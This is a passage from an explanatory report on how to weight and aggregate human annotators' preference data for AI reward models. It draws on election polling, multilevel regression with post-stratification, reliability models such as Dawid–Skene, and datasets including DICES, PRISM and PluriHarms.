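A panel can reduce the errors. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that, immediately after an election, Pew asks most members of its panel how they voted. It also checks official records to see whether they voted. Pew began weighting on the 2024 vote in June 2025. The change moved 182 of the 184 estimates Pew examined by one point or less, because Pew already weighted on party. Pew notes that weighting on past vote works best when the same kind of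 people keep failing to respond, as Trump's supporters have since 2016.

### Accurate totals and scattered group estimates in 2024

In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reviewed how these choices worked out, using 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the campaign. The polls missed the margin between the two main candidates by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 5.3 in 2020. State presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. The polls still overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 2.7 points.

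The polls also agreed with one another unusually well. In the battleground states, the standard deviation of their margins was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020. Some observers suspected pollsters of "herding", or adjusting their results to match their competitors' results. Herding would make each poll closer to the polls published just before it than to those published just after. The task force found no such pattern overall and thinks the more likely cause is that pollsters now use similar methods, including weights for party and past vote.

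It tested this explanation by reweighting pollsters' raw data. Weighting made the polls more accurate and more alike. Among the samples that recorded the 2020 vote, the unweighted data overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 9.9 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Demographic weights reduced these figures to 5.1 and 5.2. In a nearly identical set of samples, also weighting by the 2020 vote reduced them to 3.4 and 4.1.

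The same polls gave widely different results for subgroups. Some showed Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points, while others showed her behind. Estimates for young adults, White graduates and independents varied by 15 to 20 points. Small samples explain part of this, but AAPOR also points to differences in question wording, weighting and how pollsters defined the groups.

Accurate poll totals don't guarantee accurate group estimates. Weighting on past vote constrains the total, but many combinations of group preferences can produce the same total, just as many can produce the same reward gap.

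AAPOR compared polls with post-election studies and found that most also overstated Hispanic support for Harris. The polls correctly showed Hispanic voters moving towards Trump, but underestimated how far. AAPOR says that language, trust in polls and gaps in pollsters' contact lists may have caused this error, and does not attribute it to weighting.

Other errors partly offset each other. Polls overstated Democratic support in the most Republican counties and slightly overstated Republican support in the most Democratic ones. A sample could therefore have the right number of people from each kind of county but the wrong mix of people within each kind.

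The task force found that weighting on past vote could improve a poll considerably, but that some firms did equally well without it. AAPOR warns that forcing a sample to match the previous electorate can "hard-code" that electorate into the results and make a poll less responsive to real changes. People who voted in 2024 but not in 2020 leaned Republican, and many polls underestimated their number.

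### Targets from the previous election

In 2025 and 2026, voters moved towards the Democrats, and polls underestimated Democratic support. RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* reports that its average for the 2025 Virginia governor's race had Abigail Spanberger ahead by 10 points, and that she won by about 15. In *Why Polls Underestimated Democrats in Virginia*, Nuttycombe and Radcliffe grouped the polls by the partisan makeup they targeted. Polls that targeted the expected 2025 electorate did better than those weighted to the electorate of 2021 or 2024. The comparison isn't neutral, because Nuttycombe and Radcliffe's own organization, State Navigate, was a pollster in the more successful group.

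A competing firm, Quantus Insights, used a party mix close to that of the actual electorate, but its result was still inaccurate because its estimates within each party were wrong. It found that only 87% of Democrats supported Spanberger, compared with 97% in State Navigate's poll.

An experiment with a 2026 poll shows how weighting to an old target can limit the effect of updating another. The poll, from polling analyst G. Elliott Morris's newsletter Strength In Numbers, is weighted to match both party identification and the 2024 vote. By 2026, Pew's benchmark survey had found that the public had moved about four points towards the Democrats in a year. Updating the party identification target to reflect this shift raised the Democrats' lead in the race for Congress only from 7.1 points to 7.9. When the 2024 vote was left out of the weights, the same update raised the lead to 10.0 points.

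The vote target had counteracted the update because the weighted sample still had to contain slightly more Trump voters than Harris voters. Raking met this target by giving more weight to independents who had voted for Trump. Without the target, Harris led by two points in the votes respondents recalled. Too many Harris voters may have answered, or some Trump voters may no longer have admitted to their vote, so it isn't clear whether the target removed a false shift or hid a real one.

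The election result doesn't settle the matter. In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, Rothschild (2026) reports that the polls predicted a Democratic wave but underestimated its size. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) reports that the final polls had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points, while they were on course to win the House vote by about 14. But Morris thinks that pollsters mostly reached the right people and misjudged which of them would vote.

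### A rule for preference data

This evidence suggests that weighting preference data on a trait that is itself changing can remove a real shift from the results, and that failing to weight on a trait that affects who participates can make a shift appear when preferences haven't changed. This is an inference from polling, and no experiments on annotators have tested it yet.

Suppose half the population trusts chatbots and half is wary of them, in equal proportions at every age. In the question about lending money to a brother, 80% of trusting people and 30% of wary people prefer answer A, the refusal. A therefore wins 55% of comparisons in a representative pool. Two different things could happen before the next round:

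- **Participation changes.** Wary people lose interest in annotation work, and the new pool is 70% trusting. A's share rises to 65%, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting by age doesn't correct this, but weighting to equal numbers of trusting and wary people does.
- **The trait changes.** A fifth of the trusting people become wary and start to choose as other wary people do. A's true share falls to 50%. If the developer still weights to equal numbers of each, the result stays at 55% and the shift disappears.

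The polling panels suggest a way to handle both cases. The developer can record each annotator's attitude at sign-up, invite the same people back and weight them by their original answers. In the first case, this restores the correct 55%. In the second, 70% of those who were trusting at sign-up and 30% of the others now prefer A, which gives the correct 50%.

Annotators who join later have no earlier answers, so the developer needs an up-to-date target for them, which will come from a survey with its own errors. Weighting on fixed traits such as year of birth avoids the second problem, but the 2012 polls showed that it may not solve the first.

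## How multilevel models smooth the estimates for small groups

In the post-stratification example, ten older annotators without a degree represented 44% of the population. Weighting could only multiply those ten people's choices. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which Gelman and colleagues used to adjust their Xbox panel, first estimates each cell's preference partly from the other cells' data, then averages those estimates.

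### The two steps

The first step is a regression that predicts a person's choice from their traits. For the question about lending money to a brother, a simple version is:

P(person prefers A) = σ(b + a[age] + a[education] + a[age and education])

Here b is a baseline, and each a is an adjustment for one category. An ordinary regression gives each adjustment whatever value fits best. A multilevel model also assumes that adjustments of the same kind, such as those for all the age groups, come from a normal distribution centered on zero, and it estimates the width of that distribution from the data. If the age groups barely differ, the distribution is narrow, and it takes a lot of data to move an age group's adjustment far from zero. The estimate for a small cell therefore depends largely on people who share one of its traits, and even an empty cell gets an estimate.

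The second step multiplies each cell's estimate by its share of the population and adds up the results. Suppose the regression gives these estimates for the four cells:

| Cell | Annotators | Population share | Estimated share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 50 | 24% | 75% |
| Young, no degree | 20 | 16% | 55% |
| Older, degree | 20 | 16% | 50% |
| Older, no degree | 10 | 44% | 35% |

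The population average is then about 50%. Averaging the same estimates over the annotators would give 62%.

### How much of a departure survives

Shrinkage is easiest to see with a single set of groups and no other traits. The model moves each group's average part of the way toward the overall average:

smoothed estimate = overall average + w × (group average − overall average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

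In this formula, n is the number of people in the group, s² is the variance of answers within the group, and τ² is the variance of the groups' true averages around the overall average.

Suppose 60% of all annotators prefer answer A. In one group, 4 of 5 people prefer it, and in another, 160 of 200 do, so both groups are at 80%, 20 points above the average. The variance within a group is about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose the groups' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the variance between groups, τ², is 0.01.

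For the group of 5, w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.048) = 0.17, so the model keeps only 3.4 of the 20 points and the estimate is 63.4%. For the group of 200, w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0012) = 0.89, so it keeps 17.9 points and the estimate is 77.9%. For a group of 24, it would keep half of the difference.

The result also depends on how much groups differ in general, which the model learns mostly from the other groups:

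| Standard deviation between groups | Points surviving, group of 5 | Points surviving, group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| 10 points | 3.4 | 17.9 |
| 20 points | 9.1 | 19.4 |

The model also gives an uncertainty interval for each group's estimate. In the 10-point case, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 81% for the small group and from 71% to 84% for the large one. The small group could still be at 80%, which a reader can't tell from the 63.4% alone.

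### False differences and hidden ones

Suppose the small group's true share is 60%, the same as everyone else's. A random sample of five people from it will still be at least 20 points off about 65% of the time. Someone who compared dozens of such groups would find many large differences that were only noise, and shrinkage removes most of them.

If the true share is 80%, the smoothed estimate is only 67% even when all five people choose A. Smoothing still reduces the typical error slightly, from a root mean squared error of 17.9 percentage points to 16.8. But the raw estimates fall on both sides of the truth, while the smoothed ones are always too low, so smoothing can hide a real difference even when it improves accuracy on average.

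*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that, in general, replacing a group's own average with the overall average reduces the expected squared error only if the square of the group's true difference from the overall average is smaller than the sampling variance, s²/n. For the partial shrinkage used here, the squared difference must be smaller than 2τ² + s²/n, so the true difference must be below about 26 points for the group of 5 and 15 points for the group of 200. If both groups truly differ from the overall average by 20 points, smoothing helps the small group and slightly harms the large one.

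A model can also hide a difference because it lacks the right term. Suppose 70% of young women and 70% of older men prefer answer A, but only 30% in each of the other two groups, young men and older women, do. If the four groups are the same size, men, women, younger people and older people all average 50%. A model with separate adjustments for age and sex will put all four groups at 50%, however many annotators there are. It needs an interaction term, which adjusts for the combination of age and sex.

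Goplerud (2023), in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, points out that a multilevel model estimates only the interactions the researcher includes. In Goplerud's simulations, leaving out important interactions did more harm as the sample grew. Including them is not always enough. Si, Trangucci and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference*, use a model that assumes a combination of traits matters less when the separate traits matter little. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail in cases like the one above, although they saw no strong evidence of this in their own survey data.

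### Tests against known opinion

Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested MRP on 89 policy questions from very large American surveys. Each question had at least 25,000 answers, so they could treat the average in each state as the true value. They drew 200 samples of 1,500 people per question and used MRP to estimate opinion in every state. About half the states would have fewer than 20 people in such a sample.

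The average correlation between MRP's state estimates and the true values, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56. For nearly half the questions, the typical error was more than three-quarters of the standard deviation between states. MRP was still usually more accurate than the raw state averages.

MRP's accuracy depended mainly on how well facts about a state, such as its presidential vote, predicted its opinion, and on how much the states truly differed. On abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, the average correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.51 on the other questions. Differences between states accounted for 2.4% of the variation in opinion on those three subjects and 0.9% on the rest. The 1.7% that Wang and colleagues found for the most informative trait in DICES lies between these figures. If annotator groups behave like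 states, MRP could recover their differences well on some subjects and badly on others, and a developer would need a benchmark to tell which.

More complex models need larger samples. Using the same 89 questions, Goplerud combined MRP with several machine-learning methods and set each method's weight from the data. A version of MRP with many interactions received the most weight once the sample exceeded 1,500 people, the total number PRISM recruited. Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, had used such a model to estimate how small groups voted in 2004 and 2008. A preregistered replication found the same general pattern of income and voting but different results in some states. FORRT's entry on the study in an atlas of replications, *Deep Interactions with MRP*, lists the outcome as mixed.

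Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* follows up on the study by Mercer and colleagues, using the four questions with the largest errors before weighting. MRP and raking were equally accurate for the country as a whole, but MRP removed 12 more points of bias from the estimate of how many Hispanic adults had voted in 2012. MRP was also more accurate for college graduates, while raking was more accurate for White adults and for people with a high school education or less.

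Much of the improvement for Hispanic adults came from the second step rather than from smoothing. The sample over-represented registered voters by 17 points overall and by 36 points among Hispanic respondents. Raking corrected the total but left the Hispanic figure 14 points too high. MRP matched registration within each group because it used the full table of combinations, which Pew had to construct from several surveys. Smoothing probably explains why the margin of error for Hispanic adults was about 4 points instead of 7.

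### Combinations of traits in DICES

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to the DICES ratings from 252 people on 1,340 conversations. The models gave each rater and each conversation its own baseline, so they could separate a harsh rater from a harmful conversation. One version added race or ethnicity, gender, age and education as separate effects. Another let the effect of race or ethnicity vary with the other traits.

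Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself. For gender, the estimated probability was 89% that a difference existed but only 38% that it was large. Differences were clearer for combinations of race and gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women's odds of doing so were less than half those of White men. Looking only at the average for women would hide both differences. However, Homan and colleagues describe the models with and without these combinations as having roughly the same predictive power. The paper is also inconsistent about whether older or younger raters were more likely to object.

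There is least evidence for the smallest groups. Only ten raters were Indigenous. They were estimated to call 20% of benign conversations unsafe and 53% of extremely harmful ones, a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 for White raters. Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education had an estimated 3.1 times the odds of White raters of calling a conversation unsafe, but the 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 15.7, so the data is also compatible with no difference.

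These multilevel models shrink the baselines of individual raters and conversations, but their weak default assumptions pull the group effects only slightly toward zero. This preserves the differences of unusual groups but makes the group estimates noisier. For example, a catch-all category of seven people received one of the largest estimated effects of any racial or ethnic group.

The models also pool the differences between groups across conversations. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded cheerfully. 70% of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The models let such a gap vary with how harmful experts judged a conversation to be, but otherwise assume it is the same in every conversation. If they estimated a separate gap for each conversation, each estimate would be based on about two dozen people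 per group, and with the numbers in the shrinkage example, the 34-point gap would shrink by about half. Either way, smoothing could understate a difference that has an obvious historical explanation.

A baseline for each annotator can also prevent a false finding. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed POPQUORN, in which the average annotator had rated about 50 comments. A previous analysis without these baselines had found differences between demographic groups, but with them, no trait had a clear effect by itself. Without baselines, a model may treat 50 ratings from one harsh person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. The reanalysis also pushed small, uncertain effects toward zero, which could have hidden modest real differences. Two effects that combined a trait with the content of the comment remained. Hateful words affected older annotators'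 ratings more than younger ones', and men and women reacted differently to comments that named people.

### Shrinking individual rating scales in PRISM

The same formula can be applied to individuals. PRISM participants used the 1-to-100 slider differently: some gave high scores to almost everything, and some used only part of the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, corrects for this after the reward model has been trained:

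predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

The method first fits a slope and an offset to each person's ratings, then shrinks both toward the population average. It shrinks them more for people who have given fewer ratings. Raj's variance estimates imply that the offset keeps about 56% of its distance from the average for a participant with six ratings, and 97% for one with 144.

Across 1,394 participants, the typical error in predicting a person's other ratings fell from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3 with a shrunken line for each person, an improvement of 8.58%. Individual lines without shrinkage reduced the error by 7.02%, so most of the gain came from treating people separately. Shrinkage mattered more for people with little data. Shrunken lines beat the single line from five ratings onward, while lines without shrinkage needed about 20. At around three ratings, even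 the shrunken lines did worse than the single line.

PEBS keeps differences in how people use the scale but pools their views about which answer is better. Its correction is a line with a positive slope, which never changes the order of two answers, so predicted choices were 68.3% accurate with or without it. If two participants rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, PEBS still predicts the same order for both.

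The method improved predictions for 72% of participants and worsened them for 28%. Raj warns that if people from under-represented groups have given fewer ratings, the method will pull their scales hardest toward the average, and recommends checking the results for minority raters. Demographic traits could not replace the individual corrections. Of six traits tested, only gender had a clear association with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

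### Publishing the estimates before the average

A multilevel model produces an estimate and a margin of error for each cell before it averages the estimates. In the four-cell example, a developer could publish the 75% for young graduates and the 35% for older people without a degree alongside the 50% for the whole population. Weighted data also provide group averages, but these are often too noisy to use for small groups. If the developer publishes only the 50%, readers can't see the disagreement, just as with raking.

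MRP is also harder than raking to build into reward model training. Pew Research Center notes that a survey with 40 questions needs 40 models with MRP, whereas raking produces one set of weights for all of them. A preference dataset may contain thousands of pairs of answers, each judged by only a few people.

Si and colleagues use a multilevel model to derive annotator weights. Before a final rescaling, these lie between equal weights and full post-stratification weights. In the four-cell example, if the cells' preferences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the weight of an older annotator without a degree falls from 4.40 to about 2.25. The effective sample size rises from 43 to 84, but the weighted pool is 57% young instead of 40%. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the weight falls only to about 3.40. The best weight therefore depends on the question, which is awkward for a reward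 model that gives each annotator the same weight on every prompt.

All these methods need individual records. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should release them, and notes that HelpSteer2 originally provided only average scores but later added individual ones. According to Raj, the dataset still doesn't identify its annotators, so a multilevel model cannot group the scores by annotator.

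## Weighting annotators by reliability or consistency

A developer calculates reliability weights from the annotators' own answers, without census figures or records of anyone's age or education. Because preference data rarely comes with an answer key, most methods judge annotators by how well they agree with one another.

### The Dawid–Skene procedure

The standard method comes from medicine, where doctors may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Applied to annotators, the procedure has four steps:

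1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more influence to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The guesses are probabilities. If an item has a 90% chance of being a win for answer A, it counts in step 2 as nine-tenths of a win for A. For an annotator who is right with probability a, whichever answer is the true one, the weight in step 3 is:

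weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

This gives 0 for an annotator who guesses at random, 1.39 for one who is 80% accurate and 2.94 for one who is 95% accurate. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes Dawid–Skene as an approximation to the best possible weights, which a developer could calculate directly from an answer key.

The procedure assumes that every item has one true label and that annotators make errors independently. These assumptions are reasonable when annotators judge whether a patient has a disease, but much less so when they judge which advice about a brother's loan is better.

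### A coherent minority

Suppose ten annotators judge the same pairs of answers. Three prefer the opposite answer from the other seven on 20% of the pairs, and all ten have the same preference on the rest. The three always choose the answer they prefer, while each of the seven mistakenly chooses the other answer on 5% of pairs.

The majority's view wins almost every contested pair, so the procedure rates the three minority annotators as 80% accurate and the seven majority annotators as 95% accurate. The three made no mistakes by their own standards, but they are rated below the seven, who did make some. The minority's share of the vote falls from 30% to 3 × 1.39 / (3 × 1.39 + 7 × 2.94), or about 17%.

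On a contested pair, the weights raise the majority's share from 70% to 83%, which widens the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.60. Training on the inferred labels has a stronger effect. If none of the seven majority annotators makes a mistake, the procedure assigns a probability above 99.9999% that they are right, because it treats the minority's shared view as three unrelated errors. If demographic weights had raised the three minority annotators' share to half the total, these reliability weights would reduce it to 32%.

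In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated a similar conflict. They split 150 annotators into an 80% majority and a 20% minority, gave the two groups different true labels on some items, and drew five labels per item. As the share of contested items grew, Dawid–Skene and similar models became worse at recovering the minority's labels. A plain majority vote also failed, so the main problem is the assumption that each item has one true label, rather than the weights.

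In simulations by its developers, NUTMEG, a model that estimates a separate true label for each group, recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that treats every answer as either the truth or spam. But everyone in a simulated group held the same view, as NUTMEG assumes, and members of real demographic groups rarely all agree.

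### Reliability weights in preference learning

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competency β for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator with a β of 1 chooses according to the shared scores, one with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a β of −1 is "adversarial". The method estimates scores and competencies together without an answer key. It outperformed earlier methods when the data contained many spammers.

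However, people who sincerely prefer the opposite of what most others prefer also get a negative competency β, so their choices count against the answers they chose. Dawid–Skene does the same to anyone whose accuracy it estimates to be below 50%. Reversing the sign of every score and every competency leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the choices alone which side of a divided pool is adversarial.

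In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) run Dawid–Skene directly on preference data. They say the inferred "true preference" is a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct. Their method labels each comparison as a tie or a win for one answer, drops the ties, and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and an evenly split pair gets 0.50.

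In MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, the share of ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to pairs on which annotators disagreed. The method therefore removes many disputed pairs before training and reduces the weight of others.

The trained models mostly improved. With direct preference optimization, the win rate of a version of Llama 3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons annotators felt least confident about resulted in 45.2%, about half that gain, without any reliability scores. A win rate is an average over prompts, so neither figure shows whether the model now serves a minority of annotators worse.

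The reliability scores are uncertain. The lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labeled very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 has no annotator IDs, so the researchers treated each rating's position in the list as if it identified a person. Two-choice questions are also a weak basis for such scores. *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise while fine-tuning a language model, and it ranked annotators correctly in every test. But on a dataset of two-choice questions, its estimate was only 0.28 for an annotator whose true expertise was 0.9.

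### Who loses influence

The best measurements of this problem come from ratings and survey answers rather than preference comparisons. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE and two agreement-based scores on DICES ratings, including ratings from the 19 raters the dataset's creators had removed. They also used a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom had failed quality checks. They removed the lowest-scoring people in stages and compared the average response of those left with that of the genuine annotators.

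Every method moved the average further from the true average once it had removed more than about 5% of annotators. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

These methods look for unusual or random answers, but most spammers answered much like everyone else. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. If "No" is the most common answer, someone who clicks it on every question will often agree with the majority more than a careful dissenter does.

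Some evidence suggests that demographic groups lose influence unevenly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well annotators agreed with the combined labels and found an average of 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, with no significant difference by gender or politics. Weights based on agreement would therefore give Black annotators slightly less influence. But the gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so most annotators who lost influence would lose it because of their individual views.

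### The case for discounting inconsistent answers

Some disagreement comes from people who have no settled view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotation data contains many such "non-attitudes". If they are right, a method that preserves every disagreement will also preserve answers that express no preference.

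One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, a user's hello and the chatbot's offer to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found similar problems in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

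Inconsistent annotators' errors may not cancel out in a large sample the way random errors largely would. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm 13 points lower on the 100-point scale than the more consistent half. If their answers are mostly unstable, counting everyone equally makes the average more permissive, and a reward model could learn to tolerate requests that people with settled views consider dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted inconsistency poorly, so removing these annotators need not target any demographic group.

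Details in the paper's appendix weaken this result. In simulated panels of five people, the outcome flipped on 17 prompts (11% of the dataset) when only the more consistent half of the annotators could vote, and on 11 prompts when only the less consistent half could. The reported 18.6% is close to the combined total for both comparisons, 28 prompts.

In this part of the analysis, the paper's measure of inconsistency can also count real distinctions between prompts as inconsistency. The paper divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings, rather than using repeated questions. Suppose five prompts about hacking range from a student's general question to a request for a working attack. One annotator rates them 85, 90, 95, 95 and 100, and another rates them 5, 20, 40, 80 and 100. If the two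 annotators' ratings vary equally across all themes, the second will look less consistent, but may simply be distinguishing between mild and serious cases.

PluriHarms includes such contrasts by design, with versions of each request ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Annotators who give high ratings only to the worst requests will tend to have a lower average and a larger spread within each theme. The 13-point difference may therefore partly reflect a coherent, permissive view of harm. Removing these annotators could change the verdict while leaving the pool's mix of ages and ethnic groups almost the same, so a demographic check would not detect the change. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves the trained reward model.

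### Agreement with others and consistency with oneself

The two sides partly mean different things by inconsistency. If the ten annotators in the example judged every pair a second time, the three dissenters would repeat all their choices. The other seven would repeat about 90% of theirs, because each could make a mistake in either round. The dissenters therefore rank as the most reliable annotators when reliability is measured by self-consistency, although they rank as the least reliable by agreement with others.

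*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes self-consistency as a test of annotators for this reason, since filters that look for outliers can remove unusual but coherent views. Self-consistency has blind spots of its own, though, and each test needs different data:

| Test | Data needed, besides annotator IDs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with others | Several people's answers to the same item | Penalizes coherent minorities |
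| Repeated items | One person's answers to the same item at different times | Passes people who always click the same answer |
| Reworded items | One person's answers to equivalent questions | Researchers must decide which questions are equivalent |
| Swapped order | One person's choices with the two answers in both orders | Passes people who always pick the longer answer |

The second row is a particular concern because the spammers Fleisig and colleagues could identify tended to give fixed answers, so they would score as perfectly reliable on a repeat test.

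Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5–8% of each annotator's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat, and that each annotator see 15 to 20 repeats. At the 5% rate, an annotator would have to judge 300 to 400 items, whereas PRISM participants held about six conversations each. Even 20 repeats give only a rough score. If an annotator makes the same choice on 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, which is enough to spot random clicking but not to rank careful annotators.

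Careful annotators can also reverse their choices when their preferences are weak. Someone who prefers answer A with a probability of 60% will give different answers on two independent occasions 48% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such weak preferences can be useful training data. A fair comparison between annotators therefore has to use pairs that are equally difficult for them, or it will penalize people who were given pairs they found harder to decide.

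### Different readings of "helpful"

Annotators can also be consistent while interpreting the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. In the loan example, an annotator looking for clear direction might choose the blunt refusal, and one looking for emotional support might choose the small loan. Both would reliably make the same choice again, and they might still agree on which advice they would want for themselves.

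If young and old annotators tend to read the word differently, a gap between their answers may be weak evidence about their preferences. Demographic weights would then average the answers to two different questions, and reliability weights would favor whichever reading is more common. Clearer instructions would be a better remedy than either kind of weighting.

Repeated items alone can't show whether groups of annotators understand a question differently. Researchers can test for this with differential item functioning, a statistical method for finding items on which groups diverge even though their members otherwise rate the same quality similarly. The method requires data on annotators' traits and several items that measure the same quality. Researchers can also ask annotators what they thought the question meant.

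Developers sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose. Coyne notes that Anthropic, in its 2022 work on RLHF, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. This approach avoids imposing the developer's definition, and a person's idea of helpfulness may itself be a preference worth recording. But when two annotators choose differently, their choices alone don't show whether they disagree about the answers or about what "helpful" means.

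### Fatigue and timing

A single weight per annotator also assumes that each person's reliability stays the same throughout a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement fell from 92 in the first of seven main batches to 60 in the last. Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

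Agreement was 98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The long gaps were concentrated in later batches, when the students also had coursework deadlines, so the study can't separate the effects of timing, fatigue and workload. Students who labeled a tweet in the same minute may also have been working side by side.

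*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Agreement scores would not reveal such a shift. The idea is still a hypothesis without supporting data.

If preference annotators tire as the students did, their reliability weights will depend partly on when they worked. A developer who recruits older people late to fill a gap in the sample could then give them low weights because of when they worked, and mistake the drop in agreement for a change in what older people prefer.

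## Experiments that trained models on reweighted annotators

Few experiments have trained a model on reweighted annotators and compared it with one trained without reweighting. The two most direct tests are PAIR, which simulated annotators of tweets, and DemPO, which used the preference data in PRISM. Both reported gains on a population-wide measure, but neither measured how well the model served separate groups.

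### Copying the records of one type of annotator

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* tests its method of copying records from under-represented annotators on 3,000 English tweets that real people had judged as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. The researchers took 12 judgments of each tweet and calculated the share of people who found it offensive. They then simulated a population with two equally large types of people. Type A is less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B is more likely:

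type A's chance = real share − bias, but never below 0%

type B's chance = real share + bias, but never above 100%

The bias ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. The researchers created four training sets for each level of bias by drawing answers at random according to these probabilities. The last column of the table gives the expected share of "offensive" labels when the bias is 20 points and half the real annotators found the tweet offensive.

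| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Expected share "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500 others. They measured calibration error, the average distance between the model's predicted probability and the real share of annotators who found the tweet offensive. This error grew with the level of bias when the model was trained on the unbalanced sets, but with the adjusted set it stayed close to the error for the representative set at every level.

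Accuracy barely differed between the four sets, but the researchers measured it with an F1 score, which depends only on yes-or-no predictions. A tweet still counts as "offensive" if the model's prediction falls from 70% to 60%. Accuracy tests of reward models have the same weakness, because they count how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher score. If the predicted share for an answer fell from 70% to 60%, the model would still prefer that answer, but the reward gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.41. A developer who looked only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that the mix of annotators doesn't matter.

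Results for hate speech were mixed. PAIR did not improve calibration across the full set of tweets, and for biases between 10 and 20 points, even the unbalanced models had lower error than the representative one. The researchers attribute this to the design of the simulation and the rarity of hate speech (only about 17% of the labels were positive).

The error measure probably contributed. For example, if none of the real annotators called a tweet hateful, a bias of 20 points raises type B's chance of calling it hateful to 20% but leaves type A's at 0%. The rate is then 10% in the simulated population and 7% in the first unbalanced set. The error measure compares both with the real rate of 0%, which makes the unbalanced set look better. This problem disappears for tweets that divided opinion almost evenly, because the bias doesn't push either type's chance to the limits of 0% or 100%. On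 360 such tweets, the adjusted and representative models showed signs of doing better than the unbalanced ones.

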